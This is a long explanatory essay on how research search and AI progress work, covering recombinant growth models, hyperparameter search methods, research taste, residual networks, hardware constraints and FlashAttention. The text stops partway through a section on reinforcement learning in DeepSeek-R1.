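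McNerney and colleagues point out that when $\gamma d = 3$, the cost falls by about 20% with each doubling of attempts, which is close to a common figure for how much industrial costs fall when production doubles. This is a loose check, since nobody measured $\gamma$ and $d$ separately for those industries.

Most real designs have some parts with many connections and some with few. A part can improve when the searcher picks it or another part that affects it, so its rate of improvement depends on the smallest group of parts that change together and include it. The slowest-improving part eventually makes up most of the total cost and determines how fast the whole design improves. In simulations with one very slow part, the cost stayed level for long stretches and then dropped suddenly. A burst of progress after years of very little can therefore happen in a fixed design space, even if nobody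 gets better at choosing what to try.

Reducing the connections between parts changes the exponent, so its relative benefit grows as the search continues, unlike that of a one-off improvement in aim. Ignoring constants, 10,000 attempts reduce the cost to 0.1 when $d = 4$ and to 0.01 when $d = 2$. After a million attempts, the costs are about 0.03 and 0.001.

Basnet and Magee (2016), in *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory*, use interactions between parts and the way performance changes with physical scale to help explain why some technologies improve by 3% a year and others by as much as 65%. They attribute the exponential improvement itself to the combination of existing ideas, with science continuing to supply new basic ones, rather than to either of those factors.

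### When the space grows

A new component can change the distribution that researchers draw from. Suppose first that it makes every design 2.3 points better. With an exponential tail and $\lambda = 1$, the chance of exceeding any high score rises by a factor of $e^{2.3}$, or about 10. A tenfold better hit rate has the same effect, so a record of best scores couldn't show, even in principle, whether the designs had improved or researchers had chosen better among the old ones.

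A component that stretches the tail by making outstanding designs less rare has a different, lasting effect. If $\lambda$ falls from 1 to 0.5, the best of 10,000 draws rises from 9.2 to 18.4, and every later tenfold increase in attempts adds 4.6 points instead of 2.3.

Kortum kept the distribution fixed, leaving later work to consider whether successful research shifts it. Jones defends a fixed distribution by arguing that it can cover all possible technologies, past and future. Researchers can make different combinations at different times, even though the distribution stays the same. For example, nobody could have invented the smartphone before the telephone, radio and semiconductors, because it uses them as ingredients.

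*Recombinant Growth* (Weitzman, 1998) builds a theory of growth on combining ideas, and compares research to a station that breeds new plant varieties by crossing old ones. The essay *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* works through an example of this process. A hundred ideas make 4,950 pairs. If 1% are useful, researchers then have 149 ideas. Those make 11,026 pairs, of which 6,076 are new, and 1% of the new pairs adds another 61 ideas. Growth looks roughly exponential for about five rounds. Then it explodes, and each round adds so many ideas that all the previous ones are negligible in number.

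Jones combined this with Kortum's random draws. If a recipe can include or leave out each of $n$ ingredients, there are $2^n$ recipes. With an exponential tail, the best of them scores about

$$Z \approx \frac{\ln 2^n}{\lambda} = \frac{\ln 2}{\lambda}\, n$$

So the best score rises linearly with the number of ingredients. With $\lambda = 1$, each ingredient adds 0.69 points, so the best score is about 7 for 10 ingredients, 14 for 20 and 28 for 40. A tenfold better hit rate adds 2.3 points, a little more than three new ingredients do.

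If the number of ingredients grows by 3% a year, the best score also grows by 3% a year in the long run. Without combinations, an exponentially growing number of draws from a distribution with an exponential tail would raise the best score only linearly. Combinations therefore allow steady exponential growth without the Pareto tail that Kortum had to assume.

A combinatorial explosion of designs doesn't necessarily make progress accelerate; that depends on how rare outstanding designs are. If design scores follow a normal distribution, the best score grows at half the rate of the number of ingredients. With a Gompertz tail, exponential growth in ingredients yields only linear growth in the best score. With a lognormal distribution, the best score's growth rate keeps rising.

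*Innovation through Recombination* (Teng, 2025) measures how much progress in drug research comes from recombination. It breaks anti-allergic drugs down into functional groups, the standard chemical building blocks that determine a molecule's properties. Of the new drugs from 1990 to 2010, 79% were new combinations of groups that earlier drugs had used, and 13% introduced a new group. The drugs with a new group were more valuable, judging by stock market reactions and later citations.

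Teng then fitted a growth model to the data. Removing recombination from the model cut growth by 80% in the short run and to zero in the long run. Rewards for new building blocks gave the largest immediate boost but didn't change the long-run rate, whereas rewards for recombination did. The shares are observations about one class of drugs, but the growth results depend on the model's assumptions, including that new building blocks become steadily harder to find.

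### More candidates than anyone can test

Jones's result requires researchers to evaluate every one of the $2^n$ recipes. The 21st ingredient adds about a million new recipes, and the 41st adds about a trillion. Each batch contains on average only 0.69 recipes that set a record.

Jones gives several reasons to think this isn't hopeless. One is that the flow of valuable ideas has grown, as the combinatorial model predicts and Kortum's does not. The US granted 390,000 patents in 2019 (including those to foreign inventors), the number of breakthrough patents rose more than 20-fold over the twentieth century, and academic publications have grown by 3 to 4% a year since 1970. Jones concedes that changes in patent law affect some of these figures. The figures are evidence that ideas are now more numerous and individually smaller, but not that anyone has tried most of the combinations.

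The other main reply starts from a joke by the economist George Akerlof, who asked whether most combinations aren't "like chicken ice cream". Jones argues that researchers can dismiss those at once, much as a chess grandmaster ignores most legal moves. Researchers surely do this, but it changes what drives growth in the model. Dismissing a recipe without trying it is a prediction, so if the number of tests stays the same, each new ingredient doubles the number of recipes that researchers have to judge correctly by prediction alone. Growth then depends on their predictions improving as fast as the design space expands.

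Weitzman had also argued that growth is ultimately limited by people's capacity to turn abundant potential ideas into usable ones, and that the supply of potential ideas hardly matters.

A rough calculation shows how aim and space depend on each other. Suppose a group can run 1,000 tests, the tail is exponential with $\lambda = 1$, and aim of $k$ means that its tests find as good a design as $k$ times as many blind tests would. In effect it searches $1{,}000k$ designs, except that it can never search more than exist:

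$$Z \approx \min\{\ln(1{,}000k),\; n \ln 2\}$$

| Aim | 10 ingredients (about 1,000 designs) | 20 ingredients (1 million) | 30 ingredients (1 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | 6.9 | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| 1,000 times better | 6.9 | 13.8 | 13.8 |
| 1 million times better | 6.9 | 13.9 | 20.7 |

Extra ingredients don't help the blind group because it can still run only 1,000 tests, and a thousand random designs out of a billion are no better than a thousand out of a million. The group with ten ingredients gains nothing from better aim because it can already test nearly every design. A group scores above 14 only if it has both extra ingredients and better aim.

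The table assumes that new components add more designs of the same general quality. A component that shifts or widens the distribution of design quality helps even a group that can't tell which designs are promising, as long as the group uses it. The ability to pick promising designs matters more when the design space grows through recombination than when it gains a component that improves nearly every design containing it.

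### Testing the most promising designs first

Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery*, object to Jones's exhaustive evaluation and base their own model on prediction. There are again $2^n$ possible designs, and each either works or doesn't. A predictive model, which could be a scientific theory, an expert's intuition or an AI system, gives each design a probability of success. The researcher tests the designs in order, starting with the most probable, and stops at the first success or when the next design's expected value is less than the cost of testing it.

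If the designs have success probabilities $q_1, q_2, q_3$ and so on, the chance of getting through the first $z$ tests without a success is

$$S(z) = (1-q_1)(1-q_2)\cdots(1-q_z)$$

The chance that a search of up to $z$ tests succeeds is $1 - S(z)$. The expected number of tests is $S(0) + S(1) + \dots + S(z-1)$, because the researcher runs each test only if all the earlier ones failed.

A better predictive model can make a search both shorter and more likely to succeed. Suppose the researcher can run at most ten tests, and each of the ten most promising designs has a 1% chance of working. The search succeeds 9.6% of the time and takes 9.6 tests on average. If a better model finds ten designs with a 10% chance each, the search succeeds 65% of the time and takes 6.5 tests on average.

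Better prediction can raise the number of designs worth testing by turning up promising ones that nobody would have considered, or lower it by ruling out large areas that researchers used to try. In either case, Agrawal and colleagues argue, better candidates make investment in testing more valuable, and more testing capacity makes better prediction more valuable. They warn that without enough capacity to test, much of the potential gain from AI may never be realized. Faster tests also make it more attractive to test designs one at a time, which allows the search to stop as soon as something works. When tests are slow, running a batch in parallel can be better, even if some of the tests turn out to be unnecessary.

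A high hit rate isn't always the right goal. The search rule comes from a 1979 paper by Weitzman, and its general form allows successful designs to differ in value. Suppose each test costs 0.1, one design has a 50% chance of being worth 2, and another has a 10% chance of being worth 10. Both are worth 1 on average before the cost of testing. The rule is to test the second design first, because a success there would make the other test unnecessary. A group that follows this rule will fail more often than a cautious one but still do better.

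Prediction also depends on data. In *AI in Science*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) describe AI as a tool for searching combinatorial spaces and argue that its benefits vary by field, contrasting biology, which is rich in data, with physics, where anomalies are sparse. The benefits probably vary within a field too. A new component adds designs that nobody has tested, and a model trained on older designs has the least relevant data for these. Some of them may be worth testing early for what the results teach, even if they are unlikely to succeed. Agrawal and colleagues leave this value of learning out of their basic model but discuss it as an extension.

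### Learning from earlier attempts

Independent draws are a poor description of how people do research. In 700 attempts, they would have produced about 7 records, while Karpathy's agent found 20 improvements. One run is a small sample, but 20 is far more than luck would explain. The agent did better because each success changed the starting point for later attempts.

In *Quantifying dynamics of failure across science, startups, and security*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2019) tested the independence assumption on a much larger scale. They followed 776,721 grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health, the careers of startup founders, and the attacks of terrorist organisations. Within a run of failures, the second-to-last attempt was better than the first in all three datasets, though the evidence for startups was weaker. Chance alone would not produce this improvement, but the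 runs of failures were also longer than either chance or steady learning would predict.

To explain both facts, Yin and colleagues built a model in which each attempt has many parts. For each part, a person either reuses the best recent version or makes a new one at random. The chance of making a new one is $(1-x)^a$, where $x$ is the quality of the best recent version on a scale from 0 to 1, so good versions are less likely to be replaced. Progress depends on how many past attempts the person takes into account. Below a threshold of $1/a$, good versions get lost and progress stalls. A little above it, people improve as fast as if they remembered every attempt. With $a = 0.4$ the threshold is 2.5, so someone who draws on two past attempts stagnates, while someone who draws on four improves as fast as with full memory.

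This kind of learning preserves good parts and avoids wasted work, but the new versions are still random draws. So the gap to perfection closes no faster per draw than in Muth's model, and returns still diminish. Learning can close the gap faster per draw only if people can learn something from an attempt about designs nobody has tried.

The biologist Stuart Kauffman's NK model shows when that happens. In the model, a design has $n$ parts, and the contribution of each part depends on $K$ of the others. With 20 parts that can each be on or off, there are about a million designs. If $K = 0$, the best setting of each part doesn't depend on the others, so a searcher can change one part at a time, keep the changes that help, and find the best design in 21 tests. The formulas for independent draws are almost irrelevant in such a smooth space, because the searcher learns from earlier attempts.

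If $K = 19$, changing one part gives every part a new random contribution, so a design's performance is unrelated to that of its neighbours, the 20 designs that differ from it by one change. As with records, each of the 21 designs in this group is equally likely to be the best, so a design has a 1 in 21 chance of beating all its neighbours. About 50,000 designs are therefore local peaks, which no single change can improve. A searcher who makes one change at a time usually gets stuck on one of them after only a few improvements.

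Real design spaces presumably lie between these extremes, and both better aim and learning depend on that. If designs were independent draws, no predictive model could do better than chance. Agrawal and colleagues therefore assume that the scores of different designs are correlated, in a landscape that may be too rugged to understand through theory or intuition. Jones expects the results for independent draws to hold if the correlation falls quickly as designs share fewer ingredients, but leaves the question to later work.

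A larger design space can also free a stuck search. In the fully rugged case with 20 parts, a typical local peak is the best of 21 designs, so adding one new optional part has a 1 in 22 chance of improving it. With ten new parts to try, the chance that at least one helps is 10 in 31, or about a third.

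## How do researchers reach a target in fewer attempts?

Some search methods raise the share of attempts that reach the target, so researchers need fewer attempts. Others reduce the compute each attempt takes, so the same computers can test more designs. People often call both "efficient search", but the largest measured savings come mostly from using less compute per attempt.

### Random search

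The simplest method is to pick combinations of settings at random. If a share $q$ of the possible combinations is good enough, $n$ random attempts all miss with probability $(1-q)^n$, so the chance of at least one hit is $1-(1-q)^n$, the formula from the first section. For example, 59 attempts give a 95% chance of landing in the best 5% of combinations. The number of settings doesn't appear in the formula, so 59 attempts are enough whether a model has three settings or thirty. However, the best 5% may not be good enough to meet the target.

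The traditional alternative to random search is a grid, which tries every combination of a few chosen values. With two settings and nine attempts, a grid tries three values of each. If only one setting matters, six of the nine attempts repeat values of that setting, while nine random attempts try nine different values. The waste grows quickly with more settings. A grid over seven settings with two values each takes 128 attempts but tests only two values of the most important one.

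*Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization* (Bergstra and Bengio, 2012) compared grid search with random search on small neural networks with seven settings. Earlier researchers had run grids averaging 100 attempts per task on eight image tasks, and eight random attempts per task did as well or better. Only one to four of the seven settings had much effect on any one task. The learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, always mattered, but the other important settings varied by task, so nobody could have designed the right grid in advance.

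They then enlarged the design space by adding ways to process the images before training. Random search now needed 32 attempts instead of eight to beat the old grid consistently, because many of the new options hurt performance. But with 64 or more attempts, it found better models than the smaller space had produced. This is the same trade-off as in the first section's worked example, here measured on real models.

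Random search did less well on deep belief networks, an older kind of layered network with up to 32 settings. On three of the eight tasks, 128 random attempts found a worse model than researchers had found by hand in an average of 41 attempts. Random search tied on four tasks and did better on one. The researchers had used early results to choose later attempts and carried their experience from one task to the next.

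### Model-based search

Model-based search, also known as Bayesian optimisation, automates this use of earlier results. A program tries some settings, then fits a statistical model that predicts the loss of untested settings and how uncertain each prediction is. It runs the most promising setting, adds the result to its data and fits the model again. One common measure of promise is the expected improvement over the best loss so far, $L_{\text{best}}$:

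$$\text{EI}(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[\max(0,\; L_{\text{best}} - L(x))\right]$$

Suppose the best loss so far is 3.00. A setting that is certain to reach 2.99 has an expected improvement of 0.01. Another has a 20% chance of reaching 2.90 and will otherwise be worse than 3.00, so its expected improvement is 0.02. The program tries the second setting first, although it will probably do worse than 3.00.

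Model-based search aims to cut the number of attempts. Bergstra and colleagues (2011), in *Algorithms for Hyper-Parameter Optimization*, applied it to the hardest of the deep belief network tasks, where random search was unreliable, and found significantly better results than anyone had reported. The saving isn't always large. In tests on three image tasks by Li, Jamieson and colleagues (2016), in *Hyperband*, standard model-based programs did not consistently beat a random search with twice the budget.

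Model-based search works poorly when there are many settings, because a few dozen results give little information about a space with dozens of dimensions. Li and colleagues cite evidence that standard versions do about as well as random search in such spaces.

### Early stopping

A bad design often looks bad long before its training ends, so successive halving trains many designs briefly, drops the worst and trains the rest for longer. In a version from Li and colleagues that keeps the best third, 81 random designs each train for one pass over the data. The best 27 then get three passes, the best nine get nine, the best three get 27, and the last one gets 81.

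Each of the five rounds takes 81 passes, for a total of 405. Without early stopping, 405 passes would train only five designs to the end. Five random designs have a 23% chance of including one from the best 5%, while 81 have a 98% chance. Each design is still drawn at random, so its chance of being in the best 5% hasn't changed. The searcher makes more attempts, and nearly all of them use little compute.

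Stopping a training run early risks dropping a good design. If two designs will finish with losses of 3.00 and 3.10, an early measurement is guaranteed to rank them correctly only once each is within 0.05 of its final loss. Very bad designs can therefore be eliminated after little training, but choosing between two good ones can take almost a full training run. Researchers don't know in advance how early they can safely stop.

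Because the best time to drop weak designs isn't known in advance, Hyperband runs successive halving several times, varying how long designs train before the first cut. The runs range from 81 designs that start with one pass each to five designs that all train to the end. This takes up to about five times as much computation as using the best setting from the start. Even so, Hyperband was more than 20 times faster than random search on the three image tasks. On one of them, a model-based program with its own early-stopping rule did better still, which suggests that the savings from choosing designs with a model and from stopping weak ones early can add up.

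### Predicting large runs from small ones

Stopping early doesn't help much when even a short run of the full model is expensive. Researchers then use proxy experiments on smaller models or less data, and extrapolate. The usual tool is a scaling law, an equation for how loss falls as training grows. For a model trained on $D$ tokens (pieces of text), a common form is

$$L(D) = L_0 + A\,D^{-\gamma}$$

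where $L_0$ is a floor that more data can't get below, and $A$ and $\gamma$ describe how fast the loss approaches it. Suppose the loss is 4.0 after one billion tokens, 3.0 after ten billion and 2.5 after 100 billion. The drop halves with each tenfold increase in data, so the equation predicts 2.25 after a trillion tokens, and a floor of 2.0.

Zhou, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, used a scaling law to choose a learning rate without testing it at full size. They trained models of four sizes, from 550 million to 3 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), at several learning rates. They used the scaling law to extrapolate runs of about 120 billion tokens to 500 billion. For each model size, they then fitted a curve of loss against learning rate and found the rate with the lowest loss. The results fitted a formula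 in which doubling the model's size lowers the best learning rate by about 14%, and doubling the data lowers it by about 22%.

Extrapolation fails if the pattern changes outside the range of the small runs, as it does for a method whose advantage depends on scale.

### Carrying settings from small models to large ones

With ordinary networks, settings tuned on a small model often work badly in a large one, although copying them would be simpler than fitting a formula. In an experiment in *Tensor Programs V* (2022), the best learning rate for an image classifier changed about tenfold as its layers grew from 256 units to 8,192, and the small model's best value worked very badly in the large one.

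A toy problem from the same paper shows why. Suppose performance depends on $c(x_1 + \dots + x_n)$, where $c$ is the setting and the $x_i$ are independent random numbers with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The sum is typically about $\sqrt{n}$ in size, so the best $c$ shrinks as $n$ grows. The best value for $n = 100$ is ten times too large for $n = 10{,}000$. If the researcher writes $c = \alpha/\sqrt{n}$ and tunes $\alpha$ instead, the best value of $\alpha$ hardly changes with $n$.

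Maximal update parametrisation (μP) applies the same idea to a whole network. It scales each layer's starting values and learning rate according to the layer's width, so that a training step has a similar effect at any width. With Adam, a common training algorithm, a hidden layer that is 16 times wider gets a sixteenth of the learning rate. In a procedure called μTransfer, researchers set up the large model in μP, tune a small version of it, and copy the settings to the large model.

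The largest test used a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters. The small version had 40 million, and the researchers trained it 467 times with random settings, 350 times on 4 billion tokens and 117 times on 16 billion. The full model trained on 300 billion. Compute is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so the search cost, as a share of one full training run, was

$$\frac{40\text{ million} \times (350 \times 4 + 117 \times 16)\text{ billion}}{6.7\text{ billion} \times 300\text{ billion}} \approx 0.07$$

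The entire search used 7% of the compute of a full run, or about one seven-thousandth of a run per attempt. The resulting model reached a loss of 1.98, compared with 2.03 for a new run with GPT-3's original settings. It performed about as well as the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3.

Not all of that improvement came from better settings. By mistake, the comparison run used a different way of representing word positions, and it also calculated with lower numerical precision. The better model was behind midway through training, so an early-stopping rule might have dropped it.

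A smaller translation experiment compared μTransfer more carefully with direct tuning of the full model. The compute for five attempts on the full model was enough for 64 μTransfer attempts on a model a quarter as wide. With that compute, μTransfer gave better and more consistent results over 25 repeats. When both methods used the same number of attempts, direct tuning was slightly better. So each μTransfer attempt takes much less compute but is a little less informative.

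Settings that prevent a model from memorising its training data don't transfer well, and the theory in *Tensor Programs V* covers only changes in width. The paper also leaves unexplained why the best settings stop changing at a width beyond which the model still improves. *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (2025) has since given the transfer of learning rates stronger theoretical support.

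Other changes in scale can still require retuning. In *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026), the learning rate transferred across widths under μP, but a lower one still worked better for longer training. *Weight Scale Rebalancing* (2026) describes settings from a 12-layer model that worked poorly in a much deeper one. The two models were also trained on different images, so depth may not fully explain the result.

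In *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration* (2025), Mlodozeniec, Ablin and colleagues added rules for transferring settings across changes in depth, training length and batch size (the number of examples per training step). They tuned a model of 50 million parameters and used the rules to carry its settings to a run with about 600 times the compute. They also gave different parts of the model their own settings, which made training 2.3 times faster at the small scale and 1.32 times faster at the large one. Random search was very inefficient with so many settings because small changes could make training collapse. They instead started from settings that already worked and improved them step by step.

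It isn't settled whether transfer is the best approach for the largest models. Zhou and colleagues compared their fitted formula with an extended version of μTransfer on models of 4 billion and 12 billion parameters. At both sizes, the models trained using the formula scored higher on exam questions in English and Chinese. Zhou's group also found no noticeable benefit from separate learning rates for different parts of the model, which seems to contradict Mlodozeniec and colleagues. However, the two groups used different architectures, and Zhou's group varied only the learning rate in this test, while Mlodozeniec's group tuned several kinds of settings together.

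### Research taste

All these methods need somebody to decide what to vary. A group's rate of learning depends on how quickly it runs experiments, how much it learns from each one, and how well it chooses them. Choosing well takes research taste, which includes coming up with promising ideas and recognising which ones to drop.

Small differences in taste can matter a lot because projects involve many decisions. If a project needs five good decisions in a row, a researcher who gets each one right 90% of the time succeeds in 59% of projects, while one who gets each right 70% of the time succeeds in 17%.

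People develop taste mainly by seeing many ideas succeed or fail. An experienced colleague can speed this up by judging ten ideas in an hour, whereas one large experiment might take a month. Thinking harder about each experiment also helps, but with diminishing returns, since the best of 100 draft proposals is usually only somewhat better than the best of ten.

Taste also goes out of date. Suppose a group gains $g$ units of taste a year and loses a share $\delta$ of what it has each year, because people leave or because old lessons don't apply to new designs. Its taste levels off at $g/\delta$. If 10% becomes obsolete each year, the group can build up the equivalent of ten years' experience, but in a fast-moving field where 50% becomes obsolete, it can build up only two years' worth. A group in such a field has to keep running experiments to stop its hit rate from falling.

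Interviews for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) touched on how much researchers could save by making better choices. In March 2024, the interviewers asked five current or former researchers at leading AI companies to imagine a company in which 30 AI copies replaced each employee and thought 30 times as fast, while the supply of compute grew at its usual rate. Labour would rise 900-fold, so much of any gain would have to come from using the same compute better.

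| Researcher | No bugs | Better-designed experiments | Smaller experiments where possible | Better priorities (whole project) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% faster | 15% faster | 5% faster | 20% faster |
| 2 | 1.5 to 2 times | less than for bugs | more than for bugs | about the same as for bugs |
| 3 | 2 to 5 times | 2 to 4 times | 10 times | 10 to 100 times |
| 4 | 2 to 5 times | 2 to 5 times | "massively" faster | little effect |
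| 5 | 5% faster | 10 to 15% faster | 15 to 20% faster | 5% faster |

The first three columns of estimates cover only the experimental part of a project. A "bug" could include an experiment that worked as planned but addressed a misguided question, so the bug column partly reflects research taste.

The researchers disagreed about how much room for improvement is left. One argued that many people already choose experiments well and that noisy results limit how much better anyone could get. Another thought that a few experiments are far more valuable than the rest, so better selection could help enormously. Several expected large gains from smaller experiments, but one warned that some techniques only work at scale. Training on human feedback, for example, might not have helped GPT-1 or GPT-2. The estimates ranged from about 2 to 20 times faster progress, far below 900, mainly because experiments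 would still have to wait for compute. These are guesses by five people whom the interviewers knew professionally, so the range of opinion is more informative than any average.

Measuring taste directly is difficult. One early-stage test used 38 papers from early 2024 on improving language models' reasoning through reinforcement learning. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT 5.1 read descriptions of the papers' ideas, without the results, and picked the more promising idea in each pair. The test compared the resulting rankings with how quickly the papers gathered citations over 15 months. All three models did badly, and longer descriptions of the methods hardly helped.

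Citations are a weak measure of a good experiment, because they also depend on how well known the authors are and on what is fashionable. The test also left out papers with fewer than 20 citations, which excluded most of the clear failures, and these should be the easiest to spot. Human experts might have done badly on it too.

### When past results stop predicting

Random search works without predictions, as long as good designs aren't too rare. The other methods replace full tests with predictions based on similar settings, the first part of a run, a smaller model or a researcher's experience. How many full tests they save depends on how accurate the predictions are.

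In a simple model, a group uses little compute to predict the score of each of 1,000 designs, then builds the one with the highest prediction. If true scores and predictions follow normal distributions with correlation $\rho$, the chosen design's expected score, measured from the average design, is $\rho$ times that of the true best.

| Correlation | Chosen design's expected score (standard deviations above average) | Number of full tests that would do as well |
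|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 3.24 | 1,000 |
| 0.9 | 2.92 | about 340 |
| 0.7 | 2.27 | about 53 |
| 0.5 | 1.62 | about 12 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 |

If predictions have a correlation of 0.5 with full test results, a thousand predictions are only about as useful as a dozen full tests. If each prediction takes more than about 1% of the resources of a full test, researchers would do better to run the full tests.

Older results are least useful for predicting how designs with a new kind of component will perform, so a group that adopts such a component may have to go back to expensive full-size tests until it has enough new results to predict from.

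Better predictions also can't give researchers new options. The 467 runs in the GPT-3 search all varied the same six numbers, and no combination of them would have given the model a new kind of layer. Of the six, the learning rate and the scale of the starting values mattered most, and most of the others had almost no effect.

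## What brings unreachable designs within reach?

Researchers could write the program for a 56-layer neural network long before they could train one well. Choosing settings more carefully doesn't help much with a design like that. Researchers first have to change something else, such as how the layers connect, the machine that runs them, or the model that training starts from.

### Networks too deep to train

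By 2015 the best image classifiers had 16 to 30 layers. Accuracy had tended to rise as researchers added layers, so the obvious next step was to add more.

By then, researchers had mostly solved the problem of training signals shrinking or growing too much in deep networks. Training sends a signal backwards from the loss through the layers to find how each parameter should change. If every layer shrinks this signal by 10%, only 0.5% of it is left after 50 layers. If every layer enlarges it by 10%, it grows more than 100-fold. Careful starting values (initialisation) keep the signal at a sensible size when training begins, and normalisation keeps rescaling the layers' outputs during training. With both, networks of a few dozen layers at least start to learn.

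He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, found that a different problem remained. They trained plain networks of 20 and 56 layers on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten categories. The 56-layer network made more mistakes, even on the images it had trained on. So the cause wasn't overfitting, in which a network memorises its training data but does badly on new images.

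This is odd, because the deeper network can in principle do everything the shallower one can. Extending a trained 20-layer network with 36 layers that output exactly what they receive produces a 56-layer network that makes the same predictions. Good parameters for the 56-layer network therefore existed, but training failed to find them.

The remedy was a small change to the wiring. Normally a block of two or three layers has to produce its whole output from its input $x$. He and colleagues added a connection that carries $x$ around the block and adds it back at the end:

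$$y = F(x) + x$$

The layers now only have to learn $F(x)$, the difference between the input and the output they should produce. Suppose the input is 5 and the ideal output is 5.1. A plain block has to produce the full 5.1, while a residual block only has to produce the 0.1. If the ideal output is the same as the input, a plain block must learn to copy its input exactly, which is apparently hard to train it to do. A residual block can leave the input unchanged by pushing its parameters towards zero.

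The connection has no parameters and takes almost no computation, so plain and residual networks of the same depth make a fair comparison. These are the error rates on ImageNet, a set of 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 categories:

| Layers | Plain network | Residual network |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 27.9% | 27.9% |
| 34 | 28.5% | 25.0% |
| 50 | not reported | 22.9% |
| 101 | not reported | 21.8% |
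| 152 | not reported | 21.4% |

The three deepest networks use a slightly different block. The 152-layer network had an error of 4.5% on the easier test of whether the right label is among its top five guesses. A combination of six networks reduced the error to 3.6% and won the 2015 ImageNet contest.

More computing power would probably not have solved the problem. The 152-layer network takes 11.3 billion operations per image, fewer than the 15.3 billion of VGG-16, an older network with 16 layers. Kaiming He and colleagues also trained plain networks for three times as long, and the deeper ones still performed worse.

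On CIFAR-10, a plain network of 110 layers had an error rate above 60%, while a residual network of the same depth had 6.4%. A residual network of 1,202 layers made almost no mistakes on its training images but had an error rate of 7.9% on new ones, which "Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition" attributes to overfitting. The 1,202-layer design had become trainable but not useful, at least on such a small dataset.

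It is less clear why very deep plain networks fail. Their training signal looked healthy, and Kaiming He and colleagues could only conjecture that such networks learn extremely slowly. They did find that layers in residual networks produce smaller outputs than layers in plain ones, which fits the idea that each block makes a small correction.

### Machines and software

An idea can also fail because the available computers run it badly. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) is named for cases where an idea wins because it suits existing hardware and software, not because it is better than its rivals. Deep networks are the main example. Researchers had most of the necessary algorithms by the end of the 1980s, including the backward pass described above, but by Hooker's count the field took about three decades to accept deep networks as promising.

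Ordinary processors (CPUs) work through instructions largely in sequence and fetch data through a narrow channel. Neural networks mostly multiply large tables of numbers, which involves a huge number of small, independent calculations. Graphics processors (GPUs), developed for video games and films, can do many of these at once. In 2012 a group at Google used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later another group did the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs. AlexNet, the network whose 2012 ImageNet result set off the current wave of interest in neural networks, trained on two GPUs.

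In 2012, only a company with 16,000 cores to spare could train the cat network. GPUs then brought it within reach of nearly everyone else.

Hardware can also push designs out of reach. Hooker describes how Paul Barham and Michael Isard struggled with capsule networks, an image architecture meant to handle rotated objects better. Its unusual operations run reasonably well on CPUs but very badly on GPUs and similar chips, which engineers have optimised for ordinary networks. Developing a new chip takes two to three years and typically costs $30 million to $80 million, so nobody is likely to build one for an unproven idea. Capsule networks might have failed anyway, and Hooker admits that it is hard to know how an idea would have done on different hardware. The argument is therefore much stronger for GPUs, where the same task ran on both kinds of machine.

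Software matters for similar reasons. Into the 1990s, AI researchers mostly used LISP and Prolog, which suit logical rules but make neural networks cumbersome to write. Better tools for neural networks, such as Torch, arrived in the early 2000s.

Automatic differentiation was probably as important as any of these languages. Every new component needs a backward pass, and researchers used to derive the formulas by hand and program them separately. A mistake could produce a network that ran without errors but trained badly. Automatic differentiation breaks a program into simple operations with known derivatives and combines them by the chain rule. For $(3x+1)^2$, it multiplies the derivative of the square, $2(3x+1)$, by the derivative of the inside, 3. Researchers now write only the forward calculation. The benefit is hard to quantify because nobody recorded which components researchers left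 untried to avoid tedious algebra.

The effect of FlashAttention, a faster way to run part of a Transformer, is much easier to measure. A Transformer compares every token in a text with every other token. For 1,000 tokens this gives a table of a million scores, and for 64,000 tokens about four billion. Standard programs write the whole table to the GPU's main memory, so doubling the length of the text quadruples the memory needed. They then read the table back, and most of their running time goes to moving data.

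*FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) avoids storing the table of attention scores. For each token, the Transformer needs a weighted average over all the others. By keeping running totals, it can compute this average one block at a time, before it has every weight. Suppose the first block contains the values 10 and 20, with weights 1 and 3, so the total weight is 4 and the weighted sum is 70. The next block contains the value 30 with weight 4, which brings the totals to 8 and 190. The average is 190/8, or 23.75, the same as if the program had processed all three values at once. Each block fits in the small, fast memory on the chip. The program discards the block's scores after use and recalculates them during the backward pass.

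In one test, this took 13% more arithmetic but moved 4.4 gigabytes of data instead of 40.3, and it finished in 7.3 milliseconds instead of 41.7.

FlashAttention made it practical to train on longer texts. With the faster of two standard programs, a small GPT-2 model that processed 1,000 tokens at a time took 4.7 days to train. With FlashAttention, a version that processed 4,000 tokens at a time took 3.6 days and predicted text better. The clearest before-and-after result comes from Path-X, which tests whether a model can tell if a path connects two points in an image. The model processes the image one pixel at a time, for a total of about 16,000 pixels. Every earlier Transformer had run out of memory or done no better than chance. FlashAttention reached 61.4% accuracy, and a variant that skips part of the attention table reached 63.1% on a version with 64,000 pixels.

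Guessing gives 50%, so these scores are still poor. The Path-X model was also trained on smaller images first, and memory may not have been the only obstacle. A longer context doesn't always help, either. On a set of European court cases, the score rose from 72.2 at 512 tokens to 80.7 at 8,192, then fell to 79.2 at 16,384. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) points out that the amount of calculation still grows with the square of the context length, so FlashAttention raised the limit but didn't remove it.

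### When can reinforcement learning start?

Much of the recent progress in models' reasoning comes from reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. This training reinforces successful attempts, so it works only if the model already succeeds sometimes.

The method used in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), by the Chinese company DeepSeek, shows why. For each question the model writes 16 answers, and each answer $i$ gets a reward $r_i$, say 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training then scores each answer against the rest of its group:

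$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

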